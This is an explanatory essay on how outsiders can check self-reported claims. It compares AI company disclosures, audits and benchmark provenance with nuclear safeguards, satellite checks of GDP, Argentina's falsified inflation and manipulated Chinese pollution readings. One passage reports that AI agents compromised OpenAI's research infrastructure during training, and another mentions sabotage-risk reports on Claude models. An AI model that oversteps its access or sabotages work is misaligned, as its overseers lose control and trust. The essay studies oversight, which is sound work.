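# Verifying what governments and AI companies report about AI safety and performance

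## What a self-reported claim is and how an outsider can check it

A self-reported claim is a statement about a system or a record that comes from the party controlling the evidence for it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often publish claims about how well a model writes code, what went wrong during a test, and how unlikely the model is to cause a disaster. Governments publish claims about growth, pollution and weapons. Outside readers usually cannot see the files behind these claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" for any measurement of a system. Verification needs a reporter, who makes the claim, and a checker, who tests it from outside.

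One self-reported claim comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced in September 2026 that the company had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous fall. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it reached the goal "according to our measurements". The technology site Gear Live (2026) remarked that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the outcome and published the result itself.

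To believe the claim, a reader would want to know which tasks the company's AI agents got, who decided whether they had succeeded, and how much a human helped. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, running programs and reading the results.) OpenAI provides some of this information. It used an AI classifier to judge success, and left tasks out of the success rates when the classifier could not determine the outcome. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. The text gives no such figure for the days-long tasks mentioned in the definition.

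Leaving out the uncertain cases could change the success rate a lot. In a hypothetical example, agents attempt 100 tasks, clearly succeed at 60, clearly fail at 20 and have unclear results on the other 20. The published rate would be 60 out of 80, or 75%. The true rate could be anywhere from 60%, if all the unclear cases were failures, to 80%, if they were all successes. OpenAI's claim may well be true, but to believe it, readers have to trust the company's choice of tasks, grader and definition, none of which they can test from outside.

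### Capability, incident and safety claims

The intern announcement is a capability claim, meaning a claim about what a system can do. Governments make these too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, and its agreements with states require them to hand over the design of each facility, which amounts to a statement of what the plant can process or produce. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), inspectors then visit to confirm that the state built what it declared, and they return periodically.

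An incident claim is about something that has gone wrong. For example, OpenAI disclosed in the same post that it had shut down part of its training system in July 2026 after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The nearest equivalent in a nuclear declaration is "material unaccounted for", the difference between the recorded and measured stock. Small differences are normal because measurements are never exact. A large one may mean that somebody has lost, stolen or badly miscounted material.

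A safety claim is about how low the remaining risk is. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models was "very low but not negligible". METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A government makes a safety claim when it takes nuclear material out of inspection to fuel a submarine, because it has to assure the IAEA that none of the material will go into weapons while it is out of inspection.

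Claims about capabilities, incidents and safety need different evidence. A checker can rerun a capability test, at least in principle. After an incident, the remaining evidence is mostly logs, which are kept by the government or company that reported it. A safety claim is largely about events that have not happened, so it rests on an argument, and the checker has to examine each premise.

Companies do not always benefit from overstating capability and understating risk. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Under the company's own rules this triggered tighter security, and in the following week the computing power assigned to training experiments with that class of model fell by a further 59%. Experiments with other models made up for most of that drop, but the high capability finding still had a downside for the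 company.

### Why the reporter usually knows more

The organization reporting a result ran the tests, keeps the logs and knows which results it never released. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. When a company shows outsiders private material, it is typically under a one-off contract whose terms the public seldom sees, and the company can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because details of a model's safeguards can help people break them.

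Even an outside checker with good access may be unable to publish the evidence it saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The public therefore has to trust METR's reading of that evidence instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement because METR has less at stake in the answer, but the public still can't check most of the key evidence for itself.

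### Four ways a report goes wrong

The simplest way a self-reported claim can fail is by giving a false figure, which can happen without forgery. In one method the IAEA describes, someone removes plutonium from a container without changing the ledger. The ledger is then false, and only measuring the container will reveal it.

An organization that discloses selectively publishes true figures but leaves out the damaging ones. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on the fact sheets that developers publish with their models, acknowledges that developers have an incentive to look good and may disclose selectively. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) scored the documentation of five leading models and found the biggest gaps in safety-critical categories: deceptive behavior, hallucinations (confident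 false statements) and child safety. Companies could have left these gaps because they were hiding bad results or because they had never run the tests, and an outsider cannot tell which from the documents alone.

Ambiguous wording can make an accurate number misleading. OpenAI reported that its research organization used 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort" for every workday of human labor, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. The Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of "research output" for every human day. That description treats effort as output, but an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds one agent-workday. OpenAI cautioned that overall research progress would probably lag behind such metrics.

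A reporter can also mismeasure something and honestly believe the wrong number. Reviewing an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about the overall risk because of problems with its sample size and framing. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Companies can also be wrong about their own safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's reading of the company's report, Anthropic revised a past rating for chemical and biological risk after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap at the time.

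### Provenance, sampling and incentives

Data provenance is the documented history of a figure: who or what measured it, on which system, under which settings, and who could change it afterwards. Most of that history is missing for published AI scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length or the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. The outside evaluators recorded 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers recorded none.

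A proper provenance record clears up ambiguous wording by tying the number to a particular measurement. It also makes selective disclosure harder, because a checker can trace a figure back to the runs it came from and ask about the others. It gives much less protection against a reporter who falsifies the first entry, and it can't correct a bad measurement.

Independent sampling means the checker takes measurements at points the reporter did not choose. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces inside a plant with clean cotton cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, which show what people have handled there. Where checkers cannot measure the reported quantity directly, they can use a proxy measure, which is a quantity that moves with the reported one and that the reporter cannot easily alter. For example, inspectors can use the temperature and flow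 of a research reactor's coolant to calculate how much power it produced, which can show whether the operator has used the reactor to make undeclared nuclear material.

OpenAI reported that its researchers were posting fewer questions in an internal help channel, as one would expect if agents were now answering them. This looks like a proxy, but both the channel and the count are OpenAI's own, so the decline supports the claim mainly for readers who already trust the company's data.

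Sampling can catch both false figures and honest mistakes, because the checker's number does not depend on the reporter's good faith or skill. It cannot catch anything outside the sample, and in AI the samples are small. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Results from the developer alone were most common on agentic benchmarks (15.1%), the type closest to the research-intern claim, and rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%).

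Provenance and sampling both need access, which a reporter may refuse. Incentive-compatible reporting means writing the rules so that telling the truth is the reporter's best choice. The theory comes from mechanism design, a branch of economics, and *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies it to AI, with a regulator who designs the rules and developers who hold private information. Here θ is what a developer privately knows, such as how dangerous its model is, and f(θ) is the treatment the regulator would choose if it also knew θ. The developer picks the strategy s* that serves it best, and the rules turn that strategy into an outcome g(s*). The rules work if g(s*) = f(θ) for every developer, which means that each developer's self-interested choice leads to the outcome the regulator wanted.

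By a classic result, the revelation principle, whenever such rules exist, there is also a version in which the developer reports θ directly and has no reason to lie. In the proof, the regulator promises to play the developer's best strategy on its behalf after hearing θ, so a false report could only get the developer a worse strategy.

But such rules may not exist. If a safe developer and a dangerous one both want permission to release a model, and the regulator can never tell them apart, no questionnaire will separate them. Somebody has to catch at least some of the lies, and the expected penalty has to exceed the gain from lying. Under those conditions, incentives can prompt reports of incidents that no inspector would have found. They do little about errors the reporting organization has not noticed, such as Anthropic's classifier gap.

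### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if everything that should be in it is there. Nuclear inspectors used to concentrate on declared material at declared sites. Then undeclared material and activities were discovered at undeclared locations, in states that had accepted inspection of everything they had. In 1993 the IAEA began a program to verify completeness as well as correctness. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

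The distinction still affects what the IAEA is willing to state. The trade journal NEI Magazine reports that 137 states had both a comprehensive inspection agreement and an Additional Protocol in force in 2024. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the declared material. It was not accusing those states of hiding anything, but its inspectors, having checked the declarations, could not yet conclude that they were complete.

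Checking the items on a list does not reveal what the list leaves out. If an AI company reports five incidents, an outsider can check whether the reports are correct by reading the logs of those five. To check whether the list is complete, the outsider would have to search the logs of everything else the company's models did, which means asking the company for access to far more logs.

### The checker's two errors

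A checker can accuse an honest reporter (a type I error) or miss a false report (a type II error). The IAEA calls the probabilities of these errors the false alarm probability, α, and the non-detection probability, β, and generally sets α at around 1%. For a given quality of measurement, lowering one probability raises the other.

Suppose somebody removes 8 kg of plutonium from a plant where the measurement error in the accounts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 kg. With the false-alarm rate α set at 1%, the alarm goes off at a shortfall of about 4.7 kg and misses the theft about 5% of the time. If the standard deviation is 4 kg instead, the threshold rises to 9.3 kg, more than the thief took, and the alarm misses the theft 63% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 1.4 kg would bring misses back down to 5%, but it would also cause false alarms at 36% of honest plants.

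The IAEA describes how a dishonest operator can exploit measurement uncertainty. The operator takes nuclear material, adjusts the books to show the true remaining amount, and relies on the uncertainty to explain the loss. The records contain no false entry, and the theft looks just like honest measurement error. The method works better when the instruments are less accurate.

People who check AI scores face the same problem with cruder tools. Reuel and colleagues examined 181 groups of results in which more than one organization had reported the same measure, and found a disagreement beyond their 5% threshold in 94. Organizations often run the same test with different settings, and the threshold makes no allowance for random variation, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that a report is false.

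### How far the comparison with plutonium goes

Official statistics and arms control are useful comparisons because checkers in both fields have decades of practice with parties that have strong reasons to mislead them. Sometimes the truth came out later, so we can also see where the checks failed. Inspectors can count physical objects such as plutonium and missiles. An economy is harder to count, but it leaves traces that a government cannot easily hide, such as prices in shops. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), arms-control verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and AI has no equivalent so far. Anyone with access to software can copy it easily, and its makers may change it from week to week. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading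 within days or weeks.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) relays a counterargument from Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification. Because AI runs on physical chips, Baker argues, a system built around checking them might face problems no worse than the ones arms control has already managed. Baker adds the condition "with certain preparations", in a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes. Even with those preparations, a count of chips would only show how much computing a company or a country could do, while most of the claims that need checking are about what the resulting models do.

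## Official growth and inflation figures checked against satellites and shop prices

A government agency usually calculates a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produces, and governments of every kind have a reason to exaggerate GDP growth. Voters tend to keep leaders who deliver growth, and in a dictatorship a bad enough figure can set off protests or lead the army to withdraw its support for the ruler. Outsiders can check the reported figures against satellite images of the earth at night, which go back to 1992, because places generally get brighter as they get richer.

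In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared reported GDP with night-time light measured by satellites and concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35% of the true rate. In an example from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, an autocracy whose economy grew by 2% reports 2.7%.

### From light to overstated growth

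Martinez used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, including light recorded by American military weather satellites. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (Chan, Frey and colleagues, 2019) uses the same source and describes how it works. The satellites take images between 8:30 and 10 p.m. local time. After cloudy days and short-lived lights are excluded, each cell of about one square kilometer gets an average brightness for the year, on a scale from 0 to 63. A country's light for that year is the average over its cells. Martinez measured autocracy by the score that Freedom House, an American nonprofit, gives each country for political rights and civil liberties.

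In simplified form, the regression is:

ln(GDP) = country effect + year effect + β·ln(light) + γ·A + δ·A·ln(light) + error

Here A is the Freedom House score, which is zero for the freest countries and higher for less free ones. The country effect absorbs permanent differences between countries in GDP or light, and the year effect absorbs anything that affects all countries at once, such as a world recession or a new satellite. Because GDP and light are both in logarithms, β is an elasticity, the percentage rise in reported GDP that goes with a 1% rise in light in the freest countries. In a country with score A, the elasticity is β + δA.

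The key coefficient, δ, would be zero if every government reported honestly and light followed growth in the same way everywhere. In one of Martinez's main specifications, it is 0.022 per point of the score. An automated rerun of the published data, *Martinez (2022)*, produced 0.0216, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the interpretation is right.

Suppose an economy grows at rate g and its government reports (1 + σ)g. The lights respond to true growth, so reported GDP rises 1 + σ times as steeply with light as true GDP does. If democracies report honestly, dividing the slope in autocracies by the slope in democracies gives 1 + σ, where σ is the overstatement. With hypothetical slopes, if 10% more light went with 3% more reported GDP in democracies and 4.05% more in autocracies, the ratio would be 1.35 and the overstatement 35%.

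If an autocracy overstates its growth by 35% of the true rate, a reported 6% means true growth of about 4.4% (6 ÷ 1.35). After 20 years, an economy growing at 6% a year is 3.2 times its original size, while one growing at 4.4% is only 2.4 times. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy, in *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022), that only five of the 20 fastest-growing countries between 1992 and 2013 were democracies on the official figures, compared with ten after the correction.

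The size of the estimate is less certain than its direction. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017, revised April 2018), covered 179 countries up to 2008 and estimated that the most autocratic regimes reported growth at 1.15 to 1.3 times the true rate. On those figures, reported growth of 6% would mean true growth of 4.6% to 5.2%.

### Manipulation or a different kind of economy

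Autocracies could have a steeper slope without exaggerating growth, for example if they grow by expanding industries that add a lot to GDP but little light. Martinez found that the gap between autocracies and democracies remained after controlling for the mix of industries, urbanization, access to electricity and the competence of the statistics office. But these controls only account for differences that researchers have thought of and measured, so Martinez also tested whether the gap changed with the motive to exaggerate.

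One of these tests, in the draft, uses eligibility for foreign aid. The International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that serves the poorest countries, gives grants and cheap loans to countries below an income threshold. A government below the threshold has a reason not to look richer than it is. Among countries that started out eligible, the autocracy gap appeared only after they crossed the threshold and lost access to further aid. If manipulation were not the cause, something else about autocratic economies would have to change at the same point.

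The gap was also larger in years of low growth and in the year before an election. Martinez found it in investment and government spending, where the figures come from the government's own accounts, but not in private consumption, exports or imports. Household surveys give some check on consumption, and a government that invents exports risks being contradicted by its trading partners' import figures.

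The election and spending results fit manipulation well, but they could also reflect real spending. Autocrats may spend more before elections on things that count toward GDP but give off little light, such as salaries or weapons. The aid result is harder to explain this way.

Martinez also found that the gap was larger in countries without an elected legislature or a constitutional court, and in those where the central bank did not control monetary policy. There was no gap in countries that had signed up to a data standard run by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The standard may well discourage exaggeration, but governments choose whether to join, and those with honest figures have less to lose by joining.

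### How well light tracks growth

The light data have serious faults. Gibson's *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer* (2021) reports that the older satellites Martinez relied on blur their images and lack calibration. They also cannot record anything brighter than 63, the top of the scale, so a city center that has reached that level can keep growing without any change in the data. Gibson found that a newer series had 80% more predictive power for the GDP of 269 European regions. A review by Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson adds that most of these satellites were not designed for economists, and that comparisons over time are especially risky.

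Random error in the light measurements would not by itself produce Martinez's result, though, because it tends to flatten the slope in every country. Measurement error could make the slope steeper in autocracies only if the errors were different there. Martinez allowed for changes of satellite, geography and the brightness ceiling, and the slope was still steeper in autocracies.

More worryingly, the true relationship between light and growth may vary from place to place. *Illuminating the Global South* cites evidence that light follows regional economic conditions well in India, but also studies from Indonesia, China and South Africa that found only a weak link outside cities for 1992–2013. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) found that the elasticity also depends on the area's size, whether it is metropolitan, and the period. If light misses more of the real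 growth in autocracies than in democracies, Martinez's method will count some honestly reported growth as exaggeration.

Chan and colleagues dealt with this by giving each country its own slope, so a country at a high latitude, or one where people use little electricity at night, gets compared only with itself. Their estimates of manipulation were markedly lower than Martinez's. But this method can detect only changes in how much a government exaggerates. If a government adds 35% to its growth rate every year, its slope will be 35% steeper, and the regression will treat that slope as normal for the country. Their lower estimates therefore do not refute the 35%.

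### What an average says about one country

Martinez's method relies on pooling many countries and years, so it can't show that a particular autocracy's reported 6% growth was really 4.4%. Suppose that light predicts a country's growth in a given year with a typical error of three percentage points (an invented figure). The gap of 1.6 points is then about half the typical error, too small to justify an accusation. Across 100 such country-years with independent errors, the error of the average shrinks to 3 ÷ √100, or 0.3 points, and an average gap of 1.6 points stands out clearly.

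Among autocracies, the gap in the draft was larger under civilian dictators than under military or royal ones, and larger in countries with a history of communist rule. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, argue that studies of income and regime type go wrong by treating autocracies as one group. The paper separates regimes where one person or a small elite holds power from those with stronger institutions.

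Martinez's draft uses satellite data on lights to estimate that China's economy grew to about 2.5 times its 1992 size by 2008, compared with 3.3 times in the official data. But the draft also lists several studies that found no evidence of manipulation in China's figures, or suggested that the figures might understate growth. The satellite estimate adds to the evidence that China exaggerated its growth, but doesn't settle the question.

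### Overstatement in democracies

Martinez uses democracies as the honest baseline, but Chan and colleagues looked for exaggeration there too. Using data on 132 countries from 1992 to 2008, they compared voting intentions with the gap between reported growth and growth estimated from night-time lights. An overstatement of 1% preceded a rise of about 0.5% in the share of people intending to vote for the government. The pattern appeared only in democracies, and the researchers interpret it as a sign that manipulating growth figures wins governments support.

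This evidence is weaker than Martinez's. Night lights miss some real growth, such as when office workers become more productive, and voters may reward a government for growth they have felt. That would produce the same correlation even if nobody lied. Chan and colleagues also found no sign that governments exaggerate in response to low popularity, when they might be most tempted to do so.

If the authors are right, though, Martinez's 35% understates how much autocracies exaggerate their growth, because it only measures how much more they exaggerate than democracies do. If democracies overstated their growth by 5%, for instance, autocracies would be overstating theirs by about 42% (1.05 × 1.35 = 1.42).

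### Argentina's inflation, 2007–2015

Argentina shows that an elected government can falsify a major statistic for years. Checkers there could also use shop prices, a much better proxy than light seen by satellites. Inflation passed 12% in 2006 and became a political problem, and subsidies and price controls did not bring it down. According to Cavallo's slides, *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (2021), the government first tried to find out which shops the statistics office was sampling. In January 2007 it took control of the office and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index.

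In *Online and official price indexes*, Cavallo (2013) built a separate index from prices on supermarket websites. Between October 2007 and March 2011, a program recorded the price of every product on the site of Argentina's largest supermarket chain every day. It did the same for one supermarket each in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, with an average of more than 20,000 products per retailer.

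The calculation follows the usual method for a price index. For each product, Cavallo divided each day's price by the previous day's. Within each category, such as milk, he took the geometric mean of these ratios. If one carton of milk went up by 2% and another stayed the same, the category rose by a factor of √(1.02 × 1.00), or about 1%. He multiplied these daily means together to get an index for each category, then averaged the indexes using the official weights.

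The four other countries served as a test of the method, and their average annual inflation rates from online prices were close to the official rates. In Chile the online rate was 3.00% and the official rate for the same kinds of goods was 3.19%. In Venezuela, where inflation was far higher, the rates were 27.43% and 29.38%. In Argentina, however, the online rate was 20.14% and the official rate was 8.38%. Over the whole period, Argentina's online index more than doubled, while the official one rose by 35%.

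The Argentine government dismissed private estimates as based on small, unrepresentative samples, and Cavallo tested several versions of that complaint. A second supermarket, a small online-only shop for wealthier customers, also showed much higher inflation than the official index. The 597 products that were under price controls at some point did too, because shops raised their prices quickly once the controls ended. Cavallo then rebuilt the official basket of basic foods that Argentina uses to measure extreme poverty. Its cost rose by 91% online and by 31% in the official figures. For a drift between online and in-store prices to explain the higher online inflation, online customers would have had to be paying over 60% more than people shopping in the same chain's stores by March 2011.

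Argentina's official inflation figures still rose and fell at the right times. Their monthly correlation with online inflation was higher than in any of the other four countries. Cavallo found that an index using one third of the online inflation rate reproduced the official series very well. This suggests that officials were reducing the final number, which only a handful of people handle, and leaving the thousands of underlying prices alone. That is only an inference from how the two series moved, since price data cannot show who changed what.

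The low inflation figure also distorted other statistics. Real growth is growth after subtracting price rises, so understating inflation overstates it. Cavallo estimated that real GDP growth in early 2011 would have been about 0.5% with the online index, compared with the official 10%. He calls this an approximation because supermarket prices don't cover the whole economy. Correcting the cost of the poverty basket raised the measured poverty rate from 9.9% to 25.9%.

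Understating inflation reduced the interest the government owed on inflation-linked bonds and helped it avoid sharing extra tax revenue with the provinces. Cavallo thinks these gains were too small to explain why the government kept doing it. He finds it more likely that officials meant to hide a rise in inflation they thought was temporary, and then found it harder each year to admit what they had done.

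In February 2011 several economists received letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with jail if they kept publishing their own estimates. Most complied, and seven provinces announced that they would stop publishing theirs. Cavallo's index continued, and *The Billion Prices Project* (Cavallo and Rigobon, 2016) notes that being able to collect prices from outside the country helped.

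The IMF acted more slowly. In September 2012, the IMF (2012) regretted Argentina's lack of progress in fixing its inflation and GDP data. On February 1, 2013, the IMF (2013) censured Argentina for breaching its obligations. Gulf News reported in *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data* that the fund had never censured a member before, and that Argentina could eventually lose its voting rights. In December 2013, the IMF (2013) noted that Argentina had still not adopted the measures the fund had called for. The manipulation ended only in December 2015, after voters had elected a new government and more than seven years after Cavallo's daily index became public.

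### What a proxy needs in order to expose a false report

The checker has to know how the proxy behaves when official figures are honest. Cavallo could point to four countries where online and official inflation agreed. Without them, the Argentine government could have blamed the gap in its own figures on quirks of online prices. The proxy also has to behave the same way in the country under suspicion. This was easy to argue for supermarket prices, because Argentina calculates its index in much the same way as its neighbors, but it is harder to argue that a dollar of growth produces as much light in an oil state as in Denmark.

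The gap between the official figure and the proxy must also be large compared with the proxy's ordinary error. Online and official inflation rates differed by about two percentage points in Venezuela and about twelve in Argentina, so Cavallo could accuse Argentina alone. A proxy in the same units as the claim also helps, because a checker can then compare levels as well as movements. Among the five countries, Argentina's official inflation moved most closely in step with online prices, so a checker who tested only that would have rated its figures the best.

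Finally, whoever reports the official figure must not be able to change the proxy or silence the people who collect it. Argentina's government tried to do the first with price controls and the second with fines. A proxy can also get worse once people rely on it. Chan and colleagues quote the social scientist Donald Campbell's warning that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. Officials who have falsified pollution readings faced the same pressure. For outside estimates of how much computing went into training an AI model, calibration is likely to be a harder problem than tampering, because the checker needs some models whose true figures are known.

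## Pollution readings in China and Gujarat

In the 2000s China's central government judged city officials partly on air quality, which the cities measured themselves. Major cities published a daily air pollution index, and a day that scored 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day". *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2012) reports that from 2003 at least 80% of a city's days had to be blue-sky days for it to qualify for a national environmental award. The government raised the threshold to 85% in 2007.

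Officials also got a yearly environmental grade, which affected their chances of promotion. Air quality was worth up to 20 points. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) gives the formula for 2006 to 2010 as 20 × (p − 30%) ÷ 55%, where p is the share of blue-sky days. Cities above 85% got all 20 points. A city with 292 blue-sky days in a year (80%) got 18.2 points, and about 18 more days would have brought it to 20.

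Each day either passed or failed, so a score of 101 counted the same as a score of 300. Officials therefore gained most by altering readings slightly above 100. Residents were also least likely to notice those changes.

### Too many days just under the cutoff

Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential records of daily pollution in 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. They focused on PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometers across, because it was the main pollutant on 74% of the days that missed the cutoff.

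If nobody interferes with the readings, days just above the cutoff should be about as common as days just below it. Ghanem and Zhang tested this with the statistic:

θ = ln(f⁺) − ln(f⁻)

Here f⁺ is how often readings fall just above the cutoff, and f⁻ is how often they fall just below it. If a city reports its readings honestly, θ should be close to zero. If it reported 60 days in a narrow band below the cutoff and 30 days in an equally narrow band above it (invented numbers), θ would be ln(30/60), or about −0.69.

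In 61 cities, 55% of those tested, θ was significantly negative. Chance alone would have produced five or six such cities. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the 61, but Shanghai was not. Sulfur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which rarely determined whether a day counted as blue, showed no such pattern.

Some cities reduced pollution to reach their target, for example by temporarily closing factories. That would produce extra days below the cutoff without false reporting. But pollution also depends on the weather, so no city can control its air precisely enough to score 99 and avoid 101. Closing factories should therefore produce a cluster of cleaner days without a sudden drop in the number of days just above the cutoff. Ghanem and Zhang still call their evidence suggestive, because it depends on the assumption that cities lack such precise control.

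They also compared pairs of similar cities, using visibility as a proxy for pollution. Weather station staff recorded visibility and had no reason to make the city government look good. Suspicious reports were most common on days with high visibility and little wind. People had less reason to doubt a good pollution score on clear days.

Under the rules, a daily PM10 average required only 12 hours of monitoring, so officials could lower a city's reported average without inventing any numbers. They could discard the dirtiest hours and blame faulty equipment.

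The test catches only cheating that leaves a jump at the cutoff. If a city subtracted the same amount from every reading, the whole distribution would shift down and θ would stay near zero, so Shanghai's result doesn't show that it reported honestly. θ also doesn't measure how often a city altered its readings. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that Beijing did so on between 4% and 16.8% of its reported blue-sky days each year, which would be 10 to 42 days in a year with 250 of them.

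### Automatic monitors

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings of fine particles, which were typically higher than the official figures, and public distrust grew. At the time, local environmental bureaus collected the official readings and submitted them without any outside check. In 2012 the Chinese government began automating its monitoring stations. The automated system sent readings to the central government in real time and raised an alert when readings from nearby stations were inconsistent. The instruments for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so a sudden change in reported PM10 could not be due to a new device.

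Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the switch to measure how much cities had been underreporting. They found the exact date on which each of 123 cities automated its stations, 654 stations in all. For each station they compared the readings just before that date with those just after it, a method called regression discontinuity. In simplified form:

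reported PM10 = station effect + β × automated + trend + weather + month + error

"Automated" is 0 before the switch and 1 after it. The trend is a line fitted separately to the days before and after, and β is the gap between the two lines on the day of the switch. Real pollution changes with the seasons and the weather, but it should not jump on the day a city connects its instruments to a new reporting system.

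Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35% of the average reading after automation (99.5). The increase was larger as a percentage of the lower figures cities had reported before. Each city automated all its stations on the same day, so the 654 discontinuities amount to at most 123 separate events, and Greenstone and colleagues calculated their margins of error accordingly.

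The air probably did not get worse at the same time. Satellites that measure how much sunlight particles block recorded no jump, and monitors at US consulates in five Chinese cities recorded no significant one. The new system also required 20 hours of data a day instead of 12, but according to the study, this change alone would not have produced the result.

A city could have hidden its past underreporting by automating early, at a time of year when pollution was falling. Half of the cities in the first wave switched before their deadline. But in the 84 cities across both waves that waited for the deadline, reported PM10 jumped by 57 micrograms, more than the average across all cities. A year later, reported PM10 was still well above its level before automation, and the bunching at the official thresholds had disappeared.

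Some cities had underreported far more than others. Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the jump in reported PM10 after automation separately for 74 cities. It was statistically significant in 33 of them and more than 75 micrograms in 12. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger jumps. To correct the old data, they trained a neural network on data from after automation to predict PM10 from satellite measurements and weather. The resulting estimate of average PM10 before automation was 29% higher than the cities had reported.

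Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reran the analysis and got the same results. The jump in reported PM10 remained when they changed how the model handled weather, added data from more weather stations and tried other controls. With one alternative set of weather variables, the satellite measure also jumped in part of the sample, but the jump was too small to matter and did not appear in the full sample.

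### Cleaner air around the monitors

Once officials could no longer easily change the readings, they had a reason to reduce pollution near the monitors. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared satellite estimates of pollution close to the stations with estimates for places farther away. The two followed similar trends before automation, but afterwards pollution within 3 kilometers of a monitor was 3.2% lower than in unmonitored areas. Automation had a small and statistically insignificant effect on a city's overall pollution.

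Cities sometimes put this strategy in writing. Yang and colleagues found 121 official documents from 72 cities that described special measures near monitors, such as restricting traffic and coal and controlling dust. Satellites that detect heat were 10.1% less likely to observe industrial activity near monitors than in unmonitored areas. The air near monitors also became more humid, as one would expect if workers were spraying water.

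The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had manipulated their data under the old system and in cities whose leader had a better than usual chance of promotion. This suggests that automation did not remove the motive to manipulate data and that the same officials found another method.

A reading from one of these stations could be accurate and still mislead the central government, which averaged the stations' readings to judge the whole city. More accurate instruments at the same sites would not fix this. Yang and colleagues recommend adding satellite data and mobile monitors, which can measure places officials have not prepared. Still, 3.2% is small compared with the earlier underreporting, so the automated figures were probably much closer to the truth than the old ones.

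### Contracts for the companies running the stations

City bureaus still operated and maintained the automated stations, so their staff had physical access to the sensors. Some staff sprayed water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low.

In 2015 China's environment ministry decided to hire private companies to run nearly 1,500 air-monitoring stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how the ministry tried to keep the companies independent. Six companies won two groups of cities each, and each group covered several provinces to make close ties with local officials less likely. The ministry also paid the operating costs, so cities did not pay the companies that measured their air.

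But all six companies were major suppliers of monitoring equipment, which local governments bought for additional stations of their own. Fisman and colleagues collected 431 contracts between local environmental bureaus and the six companies from 2015 to 2018. They compared what a city bought from the company running its stations with what it bought from the other five.

Among pairs of cities and companies that did business at some point in the four years, the probability of having a contract in a given quarter was 12.5% before the reform. After the reform, the probability rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the company running the city's stations than for the others. Without most of the statistical controls, the difference is 10.4 points. Among cities that bought anything from the six companies, only 39% bought from the one running their stations.

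The increase came from cities whose Communist Party secretary was 57 or younger at the time of the 2018 National People's Congress. Fisman and colleagues found no increase where the secretary was 58 or older. Those older officials are unlikely to get promoted, because they have to retire at 60. An innocent reason for the increase could be that a company that already has technicians in town is a convenient supplier, but convenience should matter equally to city leaders of any age.

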